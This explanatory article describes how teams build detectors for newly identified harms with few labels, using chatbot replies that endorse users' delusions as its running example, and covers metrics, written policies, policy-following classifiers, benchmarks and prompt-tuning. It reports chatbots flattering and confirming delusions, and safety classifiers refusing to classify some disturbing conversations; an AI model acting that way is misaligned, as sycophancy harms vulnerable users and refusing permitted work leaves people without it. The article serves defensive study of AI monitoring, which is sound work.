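# Building safety classifiers for newly identified harms with few labels

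## Why is it hard to build a detector for a newly identified harm?

A safety classifier, or detector, is a program that takes a text, an image or a conversation and outputs whether it falls under a defined harm. Social networks run detectors on posts, and chatbot companies run them on user messages and model replies, to block an item, pass it to a human reviewer or count how often the harm happens. Developers usually build a detector by having people sort thousands of examples into harmful and harmless, then training a model to reproduce the sorting. Sorted examples of an old problem such as spam have accumulated over years, but none exist for a harm that people noticed last month.

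Chatbot replies that reinforce a user's delusions are a recent example. In 2025, journalists began to describe people who came to believe, over long conversations, that their chatbot was conscious or that they had made a world-changing discovery. The chatbot agreed with them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) describes a user who believed they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and whom the chatbot compared to Einstein. A detector should flag the chatbot's comparison and use the user's message only as context.

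When OpenAI released the August 2025 version of GPT-5, it had no standard test covering users who show signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced one in October. The August model passed 27% of the time and the 3 October version passed 93%. OpenAI built the test around cases its models were getting wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary use. The problem also persisted after that update. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversation histories from 18 harmed users to newer models. They found delusional behaviour in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies and about 70% of those from a version of Grok 4.20. The original chatbots had shown it in 86% of their replies, in conversations the researchers had picked for being bad.

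### Policies, labels and thresholds

A policy is the written definition of the harm, including its exceptions and borderline cases. A label is a person's or machine's judgement of whether an item violates the policy. Items that violate the policy are positives, and the rest are negatives. The base rate is the share of positives in real traffic.

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which an item is flagged. Moore and colleagues had a language model score each message in their chat logs from 0 to 10 against a written definition. They counted 7 or more as a match for most definitions, but required a 9 for those about self-harm and violence because they wanted fewer false alarms there. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms but more misses.

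### The measures

In the same study, three people labelled each of 20 messages for whether a chatbot was endorsing a delusion, and the majority view was taken as the truth. The language model flagged 12 of the messages, nine correctly and three wrongly. Of the eight it did not flag, six were harmless and two should have been flagged.

| Measure | Definition | On the 20 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are positive | 9 of 12 = 0.75 |
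| Recall | Share of positive items that the detector flags | 9 of 11 = 0.82 |
| False positive rate | Share of negative items that the detector wrongly flags | 3 of 9 = 0.33 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.82 ÷ (0.75 + 0.82) = 0.78 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would give. Here the model and the human majority agreed on 15 of 20 messages, or 75%. But the model flagged 60% of the messages and the humans 55%, so two labellers flagging at random at those rates would both flag a message 33% of the time and both leave it unflagged 18% of the time, for 51% agreement by chance. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) = 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

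AUC is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. Computing it requires scores, but it does not depend on any one threshold. Suppose two positives score 9 and 6, and three negatives score 7, 2 and 1. The positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

Twenty messages are too few to measure recall reliably, because if the model had missed one more positive, recall would have dropped from 0.82 to 0.73. Half of the 20 were in the sample because the model had flagged them, so positives were much more common than in ordinary traffic, where the same error rates would give far lower precision. Accuracy, the share of all items that the detector gets right, is misleading for a rare harm. If 0.04% of items are positive, a program that never flags anything is 99.96% accurate.

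### Positive examples are expensive

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of OpenAI's moderation system, reported that 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. If a fraction p of items are positive, finding k positives by labelling at random takes about k ÷ p labels, so finding 100 self-harm prompts would take 100 ÷ 0.0004, or 250,000 labels. At half a minute each, one person would need roughly 2,100 hours, about a working year, and having three people judge each item would triple that. A team with the budget for 5,000 random labels could expect to find two positives and would have about a one in seven chance of finding none.

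Delusions are probably no easier to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 0.01%, finding a hundred cases would require labeling about a million randomly chosen messages. That rate isn't quite the right base rate either, because it counts signs of a user's distress whether or not the chatbot answered badly. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) also points out that OpenAI's estimate can't separate delusions the chatbot helped to produce from psychosis more generally, so we don't know how many of those users have them.

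A figure closer to the target comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to grade 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for their potential to distort a user's view of reality. The models graded 0.076% as severe, meaning that the assistant confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information. At that rate, roughly one in 1,300, finding 100 severe cases would mean reading about 130,000 whole conversations, and some of those cases could be fabrications unrelated to delusion.

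It makes little sense to keep labelling items at random. OpenAI instead had its current model choose which items to label. Another approach is to collect data from sources where positives are common. Moore and colleagues requested chat logs through a survey and a support group, and obtained conversations from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages. Their language model marked nearly 60,000 of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. That is a lot of positives, but they come from only 19 people, and where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o. A detector trained on these messages might well learn the vocabulary of a few people's delusional conversations ("resonance", "awakening", "the lattice") and miss a user with a plainer delusion about the neighbours.

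A detector trained on somebody else's dataset may also do poorly on the text it has to screen. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public data did poorly on OpenAI's real traffic, where the texts were longer and the categories didn't match. For self-harm, a detector trained on public and generated text scored 0.09 on a measure from 0 to 1 that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Adding about 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised the score to 0.62.

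### A settled definition is scarce too

Even when the relevant messages are available, someone has to decide which ones count as harmful. Moore and colleagues, whose team included a psychiatrist and psychologists, began with 53 categories of message and had 28 left after three rounds of labelling and rewriting. Under their definition, a chatbot endorses a delusion when it explicitly shows belief in something impossible, or extremely implausible by the standards of shared reality, and appears to mean it. The definition excludes fiction, jokes, and beliefs that many people hold, such as astrology and the common religions, even if those beliefs are false. It also excludes sexual roleplay, unless the chatbot endorses a delusion during it, for instance that it is sentient.

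Another team could have decided each of those exceptions differently, and some are hard to apply. One participant, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with the chatbot after it produced love letters. It is unclear whether a love letter from the character counts as fiction. The researchers say they needed many rounds of revision to distinguish roleplay from sincere statements.

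Some replies also fit both labels. Raters for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a GPT-5 reply that steered the user away from a delusion and reinforced it in the same sentence. Other replies corrected the user's false claims, but often only after a short opening that seemed to validate them. A yes-or-no label doesn't record this mix. Sharma and colleagues instead used four grades, including mild for failing to correct a minor factual error, moderate for validating a questionable belief, and severe for confirming a delusional one. This helps, but raters can then disagree about three boundaries instead of one.

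Changing the definition of a harm makes labeling more expensive because the labels depend on that definition. If a team buys 250,000 labels in the first month and rewrites the policy in the second, some of those labels will be wrong, and people will have to review them again to find out which.

### Who can judge?

Even experts disagree about some hard cases. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations, and reports that they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI gives only this raw percentage, which includes agreement by chance. Two clinicians who agree on 75% of replies have a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.50 if each judges half of the replies undesirable, but 0.22 if each judges one in five undesirable.

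In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes calibrating on a shared rubric and then rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the replies. They disagreed more on replies at risk of colluding with delusions than on most other kinds. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist scored 92% of the replies a 2, reserving high marks for those that reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. Interviews showed that both positions were coherent, so the disagreement wasn't carelessness. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a number that matches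 no clinician's actual judgement.

How far this applies to a detector is debatable. Ratings on eight scales that include empathy and active listening depend much more on taste than the answer to one narrow question does. On the 20 delusion messages, all three of Moore and colleagues' labellers agreed on 14, with a kappa of 0.60 (using a version for more than two raters), but those labellers were the study's own authors and knew the definitions well. Three clinicians rating chatbot conversations with adolescents for *SAFE-Teen* (2026) had two calibration sessions and reached 0.55 on a similar coefficient. A policy can settle some disagreements by specifying, for example, whether a reply must mention that it comes from an AI. The labels then become more consistent because whoever wrote the policy has chosen between the psychiatrists' views, though the psychiatrists still disagree.

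### An early attempt at speed

Social networks faced a shortage of labels before chatbot companies did. Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) reported that it usually took several months to collect and label the thousands or even millions of examples needed for each new type of content. To shorten this delay, Meta built Few-Shot Learner, which it trained first on billions of examples of general language, then on violating and borderline posts it had labelled over the years, and finally on condensed text explaining the new policy. Developers could give the system a policy description alone, a description with fewer than 50 examples, or a somewhat larger set of examples for light further training.

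The system turned each label into a statement, such as "This is hate speech", appended it to a post, and judged whether the post entailed it. Covering a new harm then required a new statement rather than the new dataset that the older approach needed. Meta also suggested running draft policies through the system, so that policy writers could see from the near-violations it found where their wording was unclear.

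According to Wired's *Facebook Says Its New AI Can Identify More Problems Faster* (2021), Meta said its new system, Few-Shot Learner, had cut the time needed to automate enforcement of a new rule from about six months to about six weeks. One early use was a rule against posts likely to discourage Covid-19 vaccination. Wired noted that Meta released no details of how well the system performed. Meta did say that hate speech had become less prevalent, but its *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* credits the new system together with existing classifiers and changes to the News Feed, so Few-Shot Learner's share of the decline is unknown. The speed also depended on years of labels for older harms, which a young company would not have had. By 2026, Moore and colleagues were able to start with a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and have it apply all 28 definitions to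 their chat logs without training it on any labels.

Giving a language model a written policy in this way replaces labelled examples with a definition. Few-shot learning adds a handful of examples, either in the prompt or through light training. In active learning, the current model selects which items people label next, so they spend less time on obvious negatives. Weak supervision trains a detector on the combined labels from several low-effort, unreliable sources, such as keyword rules. In model-assisted labelling, a language model proposes labels and people check some or all of them. Model-generated examples fill in for positives that real traffic hasn't yet supplied.

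## Can a written policy replace labelled examples?

A team with no labelled examples of a harm can still describe it in a written policy. In zero-shot classification, the team gives a language model the policy and one item, such as a chatbot reply, and the model classifies the item without having trained on examples of the new harm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that an ordinary classifier never sees the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the items labelled unsafe have in common, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining, whereas a team using zero-shot classification can edit the policy text instead.

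OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) set out the procedure:

1. Policy experts write the policy, choose a small number of items and label them according to it. These items are the gold set.
2. The model receives the policy and each item, without the experts' labels, and gives its own verdict.
3. The experts go through the disagreements, ask the model for its reasons and look for wording that allows two readings.
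4. They rewrite the policy and run the model again, until they are satisfied.

OpenAI said this shortened the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. Newer models usually write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so the experts can read the reasoning straight away.

When the model and the expert disagree, the policy may be ambiguous, the model may have misapplied a clear rule, or the expert may have made a mistake. The model's reasoning can help to tell these apart, though not reliably. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that isn't in the policy. It is safer to change the suspect sentence in the policy, run the item again and see whether the verdict changes.

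A written policy replaces the labels used for training, but the team still needs some labels for checking, including fresh ones from time to time. If people keep editing the policy until the model's labels match theirs on 50 items, the match rate on those items will overstate how well the model does on the next 50.

### A policy for the running example

An online guide, *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, recommends four parts for a policy: the instruction, definitions of the key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few short boundary examples. A first draft for replies that reinforce delusions might look like this:

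> Judge only the chatbot's latest reply, using the earlier messages as context. Answer "violates" or "does not violate" and give the number of the rule that decided it. A delusional belief is something the user takes to be true that is impossible or wildly implausible. Beliefs that a religion or a large community shares do not count. A reply violates the policy if it (1) says or implies that a delusional belief is true, or (2) gives the user new reasons to hold one. A reply does not violate the policy if it (3) sympathises with the user's feelings without confirming the belief, or (4) is part of a story, a game or a joke. For example, "Your equations do overturn physics" violates rule 1. "That sounds frightening, but I don't think your neighbour can hear your thoughts" does not violate the policy, under rule 3.

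Suppose a user asks for help with a novel whose heroine receives messages from a star. Forty messages later, the user writes that the star has begun to speak to them as well. The chatbot answers, in the voice of the novel, that the star chose them long ago. The model returns "does not violate" and cites rule 4, but the psychiatrist who labelled the gold set marked the reply as a violation. The model applied the rule as written. The reply is part of a story, and the policy doesn't say when a story ends. The team could rewrite the rule:

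> (4) The reply is part of a story, a game or a joke, and the user is treating it as one. If the user describes the events as really happening to them, this exemption ends, even if the chatbot stays in character.

The new rule matches the psychiatrist's answer in this case, but it will probably give the wrong answer when a user plays a character who insists that the events are real. The team can add another condition for that or accept a few errors. Policies tend to grow longer this way, and their rules come to depend on one another.

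OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection or make filters too broad. OpenAI therefore published policies for six risks to teenagers, including romantic or violent roleplay, as prompts that developers can adapt. One of the organisations it consulted, everyone.ai, wrote another policy on exclusivity and overreliance, a topic similar to the running example.

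A language model can help draft the policy. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 detailed rules by hand and expanded them to 5,000 in sessions with three language models. They then reviewed the rules themselves and removed any that were ambiguous or badly formed. For the delusion policy, a model could quickly propose alternative wordings of rule 4 and a few dozen conversations that those wordings would classify differently, but the team would still have to choose the wording.

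### A model trained to apply policies

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run, which take a policy and an item and return a verdict with written reasoning. OpenAI made them by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models, following an approach it had developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI says it trained the internal tool by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding the model when its judgement matched that of human experts. The approach therefore still uses labelled examples, but for other policies. The hope is that a model trained on many policies can apply one that was not in its training.

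For its internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's verdict matched the expert label under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, against 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, and 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it was based on. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. These scores understate how often the models were right on a single policy. If each item had five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently, would be right on all five only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy from these scores.

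On the moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, the same model reached an F1 of 82.9%, against 79.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 80.4% for the original gpt-oss model. Training on policies therefore added only 2.5 points, compared with nearly 14 on the first test. The gain was probably smaller because the 2022 set covers familiar harms such as hate and self-harm, which a general model can recognise without much help from a policy. On ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 79.3%, slightly below gpt-5-thinking at 81.0%.

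The 82.9% may be optimistic for a newly identified harm, which is less familiar. The closest figure for the running example is an F1 of 0.78, based on only 20 messages, which an untrained general model achieved using Moore and colleagues' written definition.

OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks. It doesn't say how large the gap is. The gap hardly matters in the first weeks of a new harm, when nobody has that many labels, but it matters more as labels accumulate. A model that reasons about every item is also slow and expensive to run, which strengthens the case for switching to a trained classifier at that point.

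### Long policies and exceptions

The policy above has four rules, but real policies can have dozens. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tests how well models apply such policies. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, with three policies of increasing difficulty for each conversation. The model must list all the rules a conversation violates, and no others.

Policies at the first level have about 16 rules, which the model can judge one by one. Some are distractors that relate to the topic of the conversation but don't apply to what the chatbot did. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. In one conversation, the chatbot breaks a rule by explaining how to use a named person's social media posts without adding that this isn't legal advice. An exception waives that rule because the user is under deadline pressure,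 but it requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers have approved. The chatbot doesn't do this, so it violates the exception instead of the rule. Policies at the third level use an invented framework with its own terms and concepts, so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge about safety.

Zhang and colleagues gave most models the whole policy at once. They also tested some models one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already arranged. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model found the exact set of violated rules.

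| Model | Input | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Exact-set scoring is much stricter than a yes-or-no verdict. The average conversation violates five to seven rules, and a model that finds five out of six gets no credit, even though it would have been right to flag the conversation. Scores also depend on the number of rules in the policy. If a model judges each rule correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* rules right with probability *aⁿ*. Under these assumptions, GPT-5.5's 54.0% on policies of 16 rules corresponds to about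 96% accuracy per rule, as does its 35.3% on policies of 29 rules. Its 12.9% at the third level corresponds to about 94%. Much of the fall from the first level to the second could therefore come from the larger number of rules, and a model should score considerably higher than the headline figures on a short policy for a single harm.

But 96% per rule may not be good enough for a rare harm. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion in roughly one conversation in 1,300. A detector that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless conversations would produce about 52 false alarms for every real case.

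The results for gpt-oss-safeguard suggest that a model can apply a policy with exceptions more accurately one rule at a time. Given the whole policy, the model almost never found the exact set once there were exceptions, but it did so 42.3% of the time when it judged the rules separately. Hoover and colleagues had already noticed, when building their training data, that general-purpose models judged best one rule at a time, so they had GPT-4o label each rule separately and then combined the answers. However, a policy of 29 rules takes 29 calls to the model, and someone has to work out which exceptions belong with which rule. The method also made GPT-5.5 slightly worse on the separate rules of the first level.

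Some of the errors that Zhang and colleagues describe would especially hurt a delusion detector. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot endorsed a claim when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. A good reply to a deluded user often repeats the belief in order to question it, and might be flagged for that. At the second level, exceptions caused most of the errors for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it shouldn't apply. The word "novel" in the user's first message could cause this mistake with rule 4.

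Refusals are another problem. GPT-5.5 declined to classify 7.9% of the cases and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and the scores exclude those cases. A team whose detector refuses to classify disturbing conversations will need another way to handle them.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Language models wrote the conversations and the policies, and a majority vote of three models decided the correct labels. Domain experts who checked a random sample agreed with those labels over 90% of the time, so a good many of the apparent errors could still be errors in the labels. The scores also come from models available by June 2026 and depend on how much reasoning those models do. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to its highest setting increased its score on a more lenient measure, which accepts a near match, by 5.5 points at the second level and 14.5 points at the third. When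 Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets the model work through a task in steps, its exact matches at the second level rose from 33.3% to 41.1% on a subset of the cases.

### Does the model follow the policy or its own idea of harm?

A model can give the right verdict without following the written policy. If a policy forbids threats and a message contains one, a model that ignores the policy and flags whatever looks harmful will still be correct. Ignoring the policy changes the verdict only when the policy differs from what the model already treats as harmful, which may well happen with a newly identified harm. For example, much of what a policy on delusions forbids is warm agreement with the user, which looks like good service.

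Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard for policies that developers write themselves, which makes it a useful test case. They trained Qwen3, a family of open models, on 40,000 conversations with custom policies and 40,000 examples from ordinary safety datasets, then used reinforcement learning on 11,000 more samples from the same mixture. The rules extended well beyond safety and included "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion". On a test set of 543 handcrafted conversations, with rules that didn't appear in training, the version with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 73.1%. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1%, and Meta's LlamaGuard3, which was trained on a fixed list of harms, scored only 13.1%.

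A smaller Qwen3 model scored 26.7% on the same test before training, 33.3% after training on the safety datasets alone, and 75.4% after training on the varied policies alone. Hoover and colleagues showed that training on familiar harms does little to help a model apply an unfamiliar rule, but they did not show that DynaGuard bases its verdict on the rule that the conversation breaks.

In *LPG* (May 2026), Li, Zhao and Xiao tested this by taking conversations that violated a policy and removing only the violated rules. The correct verdict then becomes "safe", because no remaining rule forbids what happened. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%, and DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%.

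By contrast, when Li and colleagues removed the entire policy, all three models classified almost everything as safe. DynaGuard seems to need a list of rules to flag anything, but its classifications then appear to depend more on how the conversation looks than on which rules are in the list.

The 64% for the plain Qwen3 model may overstate how well it adjusts to a rule's removal. Its F1 with the full policy was only 27%, so it probably missed most violations to begin with, and a model that tends to answer "safe" will often seem to adjust when a rule is removed. This tendency doesn't explain the gap between DynaGuard and the reasoning model, whose F1 scores with the full policy were almost the same, at 57% and 55%.

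In a second test, Li and colleagues kept all the rules but changed their order, which shouldn't affect the verdict. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. The reasoning model's accuracy barely changed, but its verdicts were consistent across orders only 89% of the time. These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. Li and colleagues were also presenting a competing detector, which is another reason for caution. A team can run both tests on its own policy with little effort. If a reply violates only rule 1 of the delusion policy, deleting rule 1 should change the verdict, and moving it to the end should not.

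Unfamiliar policies also make a model's confidence harder to use. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) compared safety classifiers' confidence with their accuracy on input formats such as supplied policies and AI agent logs. Every publicly available classifier they tested was off by more than 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format, as if it reported over 90% confidence but was right 60% of the time. A team that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would then send many of the wrong ones. Even if a written policy replaced labelled examples for everything else, the team would still need some to choose a sensible threshold.

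### The same picture under different policies

Images allow a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the picture the same and change only the policy. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 265 images and wrote 28 policies for settings such as family-safe platforms, journalism and medical education. For instance, a medical policy allows nudity in a medical picture, but a family-safe policy forbids it. Nearly every image is tested under at least one policy that forbids it and at least one that permits it.

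The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs in which the image is the same but the correct verdict differs. A model gets credit for a pair only if both its verdicts are right. A model that decides from the image alone gives the same verdict twice and scores zero, while tossing a coin for each verdict would score 25%.

| Model | F1 (%) | Policy Shift Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
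| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety model, has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes. Someone who looked only at F1 would have chosen the wrong model for a new policy. People who took the test without seeing the labels were right 88–90% of the time, so the policies were clear enough to apply.

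Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested models under five policies, some of which contradict common sense. They used an image editor to make a harmless twin of each unsafe picture, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera, and had people label 62 such pairs under the five policies. The strictest policy forbids even a kiss, and under the most permissive one every image counts as safe. Under that permissive policy, QwenGuard-7B, a specialised safety model, flagged 84% of the images (16% accuracy), although half were harmless twins. GLM-4V-9B, a general-purpose model, flagged all of them. Piao and colleagues attribute such results to a mismatch between the models' built-in safety criteria and the policies they were given. The models' F1 scores under the other four policies are harder to compare, because F1 tends to be lower when violations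 are rare, and the share of violations varies widely between policies.

Training can reduce the problem. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on matched pairs, each showing the same image under a policy that blocks it and one that allows it, and penalised the model unless it scored the blocking case clearly higher. Without that penalty, the F1 of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 76.9% to 59.2%. The skill carried over only partly to new policies, as the same model's F1 was 86.8% under the kinds of policy it had trained on and 67.0% under policies held back from training.

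It is less clear how much written reasoning helps. It helped the small Qwen3 model in the rule-deletion test, and it raised the Policy Shift Score of an untrained Qwen3.5 model from 18.6% to 29.8%. But when Song and colleagues trained their own model to reason in writing before its verdict, its F1 was 12 points lower than when they trained it to give the verdict alone. Perhaps reasoning makes up for a lack of training on changing policies, and helps less once a model has had that training.

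Matched pairs are also an easy way to check a text detector. For the delusion policy, a team could run the reply about the star under both versions of rule 4. The verdict should be "does not violate" under the first version and "violates" under the second. If the verdict is the same under both, the model isn't using the revision, and further rewording may not help.

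## How much does a handful of labelled examples add?

When rewording the policy stops helping, a team can show the model labelled examples. Suppose the team building the delusion detector has 80 chatbot replies that its psychiatrists labelled, half of them as violations. It can paste a few into the prompt or use all 80 for training.

| Method | What the labels change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
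| Few-shot prompting | The text of the prompt | The whole model |
| Prompt-tuning | A short prefix of learned numbers in front of the input | The whole model |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, or a smaller set of weights added to them | Nothing, or the original weights |
| Activation probe | A small separate classifier that reads the model's internal activations | The whole model |

All four rely on what the model learned before anyone labelled any examples. If the model can already distinguish sympathy from agreement, a few labels may be enough to get it to use that distinction, but if it can't, 80 labels are unlikely to teach it.

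The methods also differ in the access they need. Few-shot prompting works with any model that accepts text. The other three usually need the model's weights or activations. A company can therefore probe its own chatbot, but an outside group would have to run the conversations through an open model.

### Examples in the prompt

In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains the policy, then a few labelled examples, then the item to classify. The examples can show things that are hard to put into a rule, such as how warm a reply can be before it counts as agreement.

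The gain can be very small. In *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision*, Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested a Google model with 540 billion parameters on toxic comments. Given only the policy, the model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and negatives) of 80.1%. Adding a few worked examples raised this to 80.5%. Recall rose from 73% to 77%, but the false positive rate also rose, from 13% to 16.5%. A team could get much the same effect by lowering the threshold for flagging a comment.

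Examples can also make a model flag less. When Mittal and colleagues added one extremely abusive comment to the prompt as an example of toxicity, the model flagged 1,166 of 5,000 comments instead of 1,441. They suggest that the model treats examples as typical cases, so an extreme one makes it flag only more severe comments. This was a single test on a 2022 model, but the first known cases of a new harm are often the dramatic ones that reached the newspapers. If the only positive examples are a faster-than-light drive and a comparison to Einstein, the model might not flag a reply that quietly agrees that the neighbours are listening. Borderline cases are probably better examples.

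Later results are mixed. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) gave a version of GPT-4o between 1 and 32 randomly chosen examples and found no benefit on any task. On harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the results worse. One possible reason is that many of the passages were hundreds of tokens (word pieces) long. Length would be a bigger problem for delusions, where an example may need a long stretch of conversation to make sense. Another possibility is that the examples added little to what the model had already learned about harassment and violence. Examples might help more with a new harm that has an unusual boundary.

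Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), who work at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, tested a less familiar boundary in *CaseLaw*. They had moderators use a four-level scale to grade posts that set men and women against each other. When a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters was given only the policy, its precision averaged 50% across the four levels. Adding labelled examples retrieved for each post raised this to 65%. The system drew those examples from a library of 40,000 labelled posts, so a team with 80 labels should expect a smaller gain.

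Lu and colleagues then changed the policy, which altered the correct label for 20% of the posts. The examples in the library kept their old labels, and the model's average precision fell to 54%. Without examples, it fell to 46%, so outdated examples were still better than none, but they helped much less than before. A team that changes its policy should recheck the examples in its prompt, which takes a few minutes for a dozen examples.

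It is hard to know in advance how many examples to use. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built image classifiers and tested them on eight categories missing from their training data, including gambling, cults and bullying. Because harmful images are hard to collect, they wrote the examples as text, based on each category's definition. The 8-billion-parameter model did best with four examples and got worse with more, up to the maximum of ten tested. The 2-billion-parameter model did poorly with any number and tended to choose categories it had trained on. GPT-4o's results hardly changed with the number of examples.

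Examples written from a definition are an extension of the policy, and a team can write them before it has found any real cases. The 8-billion-parameter model also did better when the examples were detailed and in a fixed format. More examples can make results worse, so it helps to try zero, four and ten on the gold set before choosing a number.

### Prompt-tuning with 80 examples

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Prompt-tuning puts a few extra vectors in front of the input and adjusts them until the model gives the right labels as often as possible. The extra vectors don't have to correspond to words, and the model's own weights don't change, so one copy of the model can serve many detectors, each with its own extra vectors.

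Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues tested this in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023) on PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters. For most tasks they adjusted ten vectors of 8,192 numbers each, or 81,920 numbers in total, about one for every 750,000 parameters in the model. Adjusting so few numbers leaves less capacity to memorise a small dataset.

They used seven datasets. Five covered offensive dialogue, one contained newspaper comments labelled for traits such as sarcasm, and the last contained answers to controversial questions. They trained on 10 to 2,000 examples, half of them positive, and averaged the results over three random samples. The table gives F1 scores for the dialogue datasets. BERT, in the last column, is a much smaller model from 2018 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 24,000 examples.

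| Dataset | PaLM, best few-shot prompt | PaLM, tuned on 80 | PaLM, tuned on 2,000 | BERT, 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single offensive messages | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Single messages written to fool a classifier | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Conversations between people | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Conversations with a chatbot, last two messages | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.68 | – |
| Conversations with a chatbot, last four messages | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 | – |

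On the messages written to fool a classifier, training on 80 examples worked better than either few-shot prompting with 12 examples or the BERT model trained on 300 times as much data. Few-shot prompting was slightly better on the ordinary offensive messages, and it was also better on two of the seven labels for newspaper comments.

Much of the advantage over BERT probably comes from PaLM itself. PaLM matched BERT's 0.67 with at most 12 examples in its prompt and no training. Prompt-tuning a smaller model, T5 XXL with 11 billion parameters, gave an F1 of only 0.18 with 80 examples, but 0.91 with 2,000. A team that uses a small model to save money may therefore need many more labels.

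The figure of 80 also understates the labelling effort. On the dialogue and newspaper tasks, Mozes and colleagues used another 500 labelled examples to choose which version of the prefix to keep. Half of the 80 examples were positive, and finding 40 positive examples of a rare harm can require a long search.

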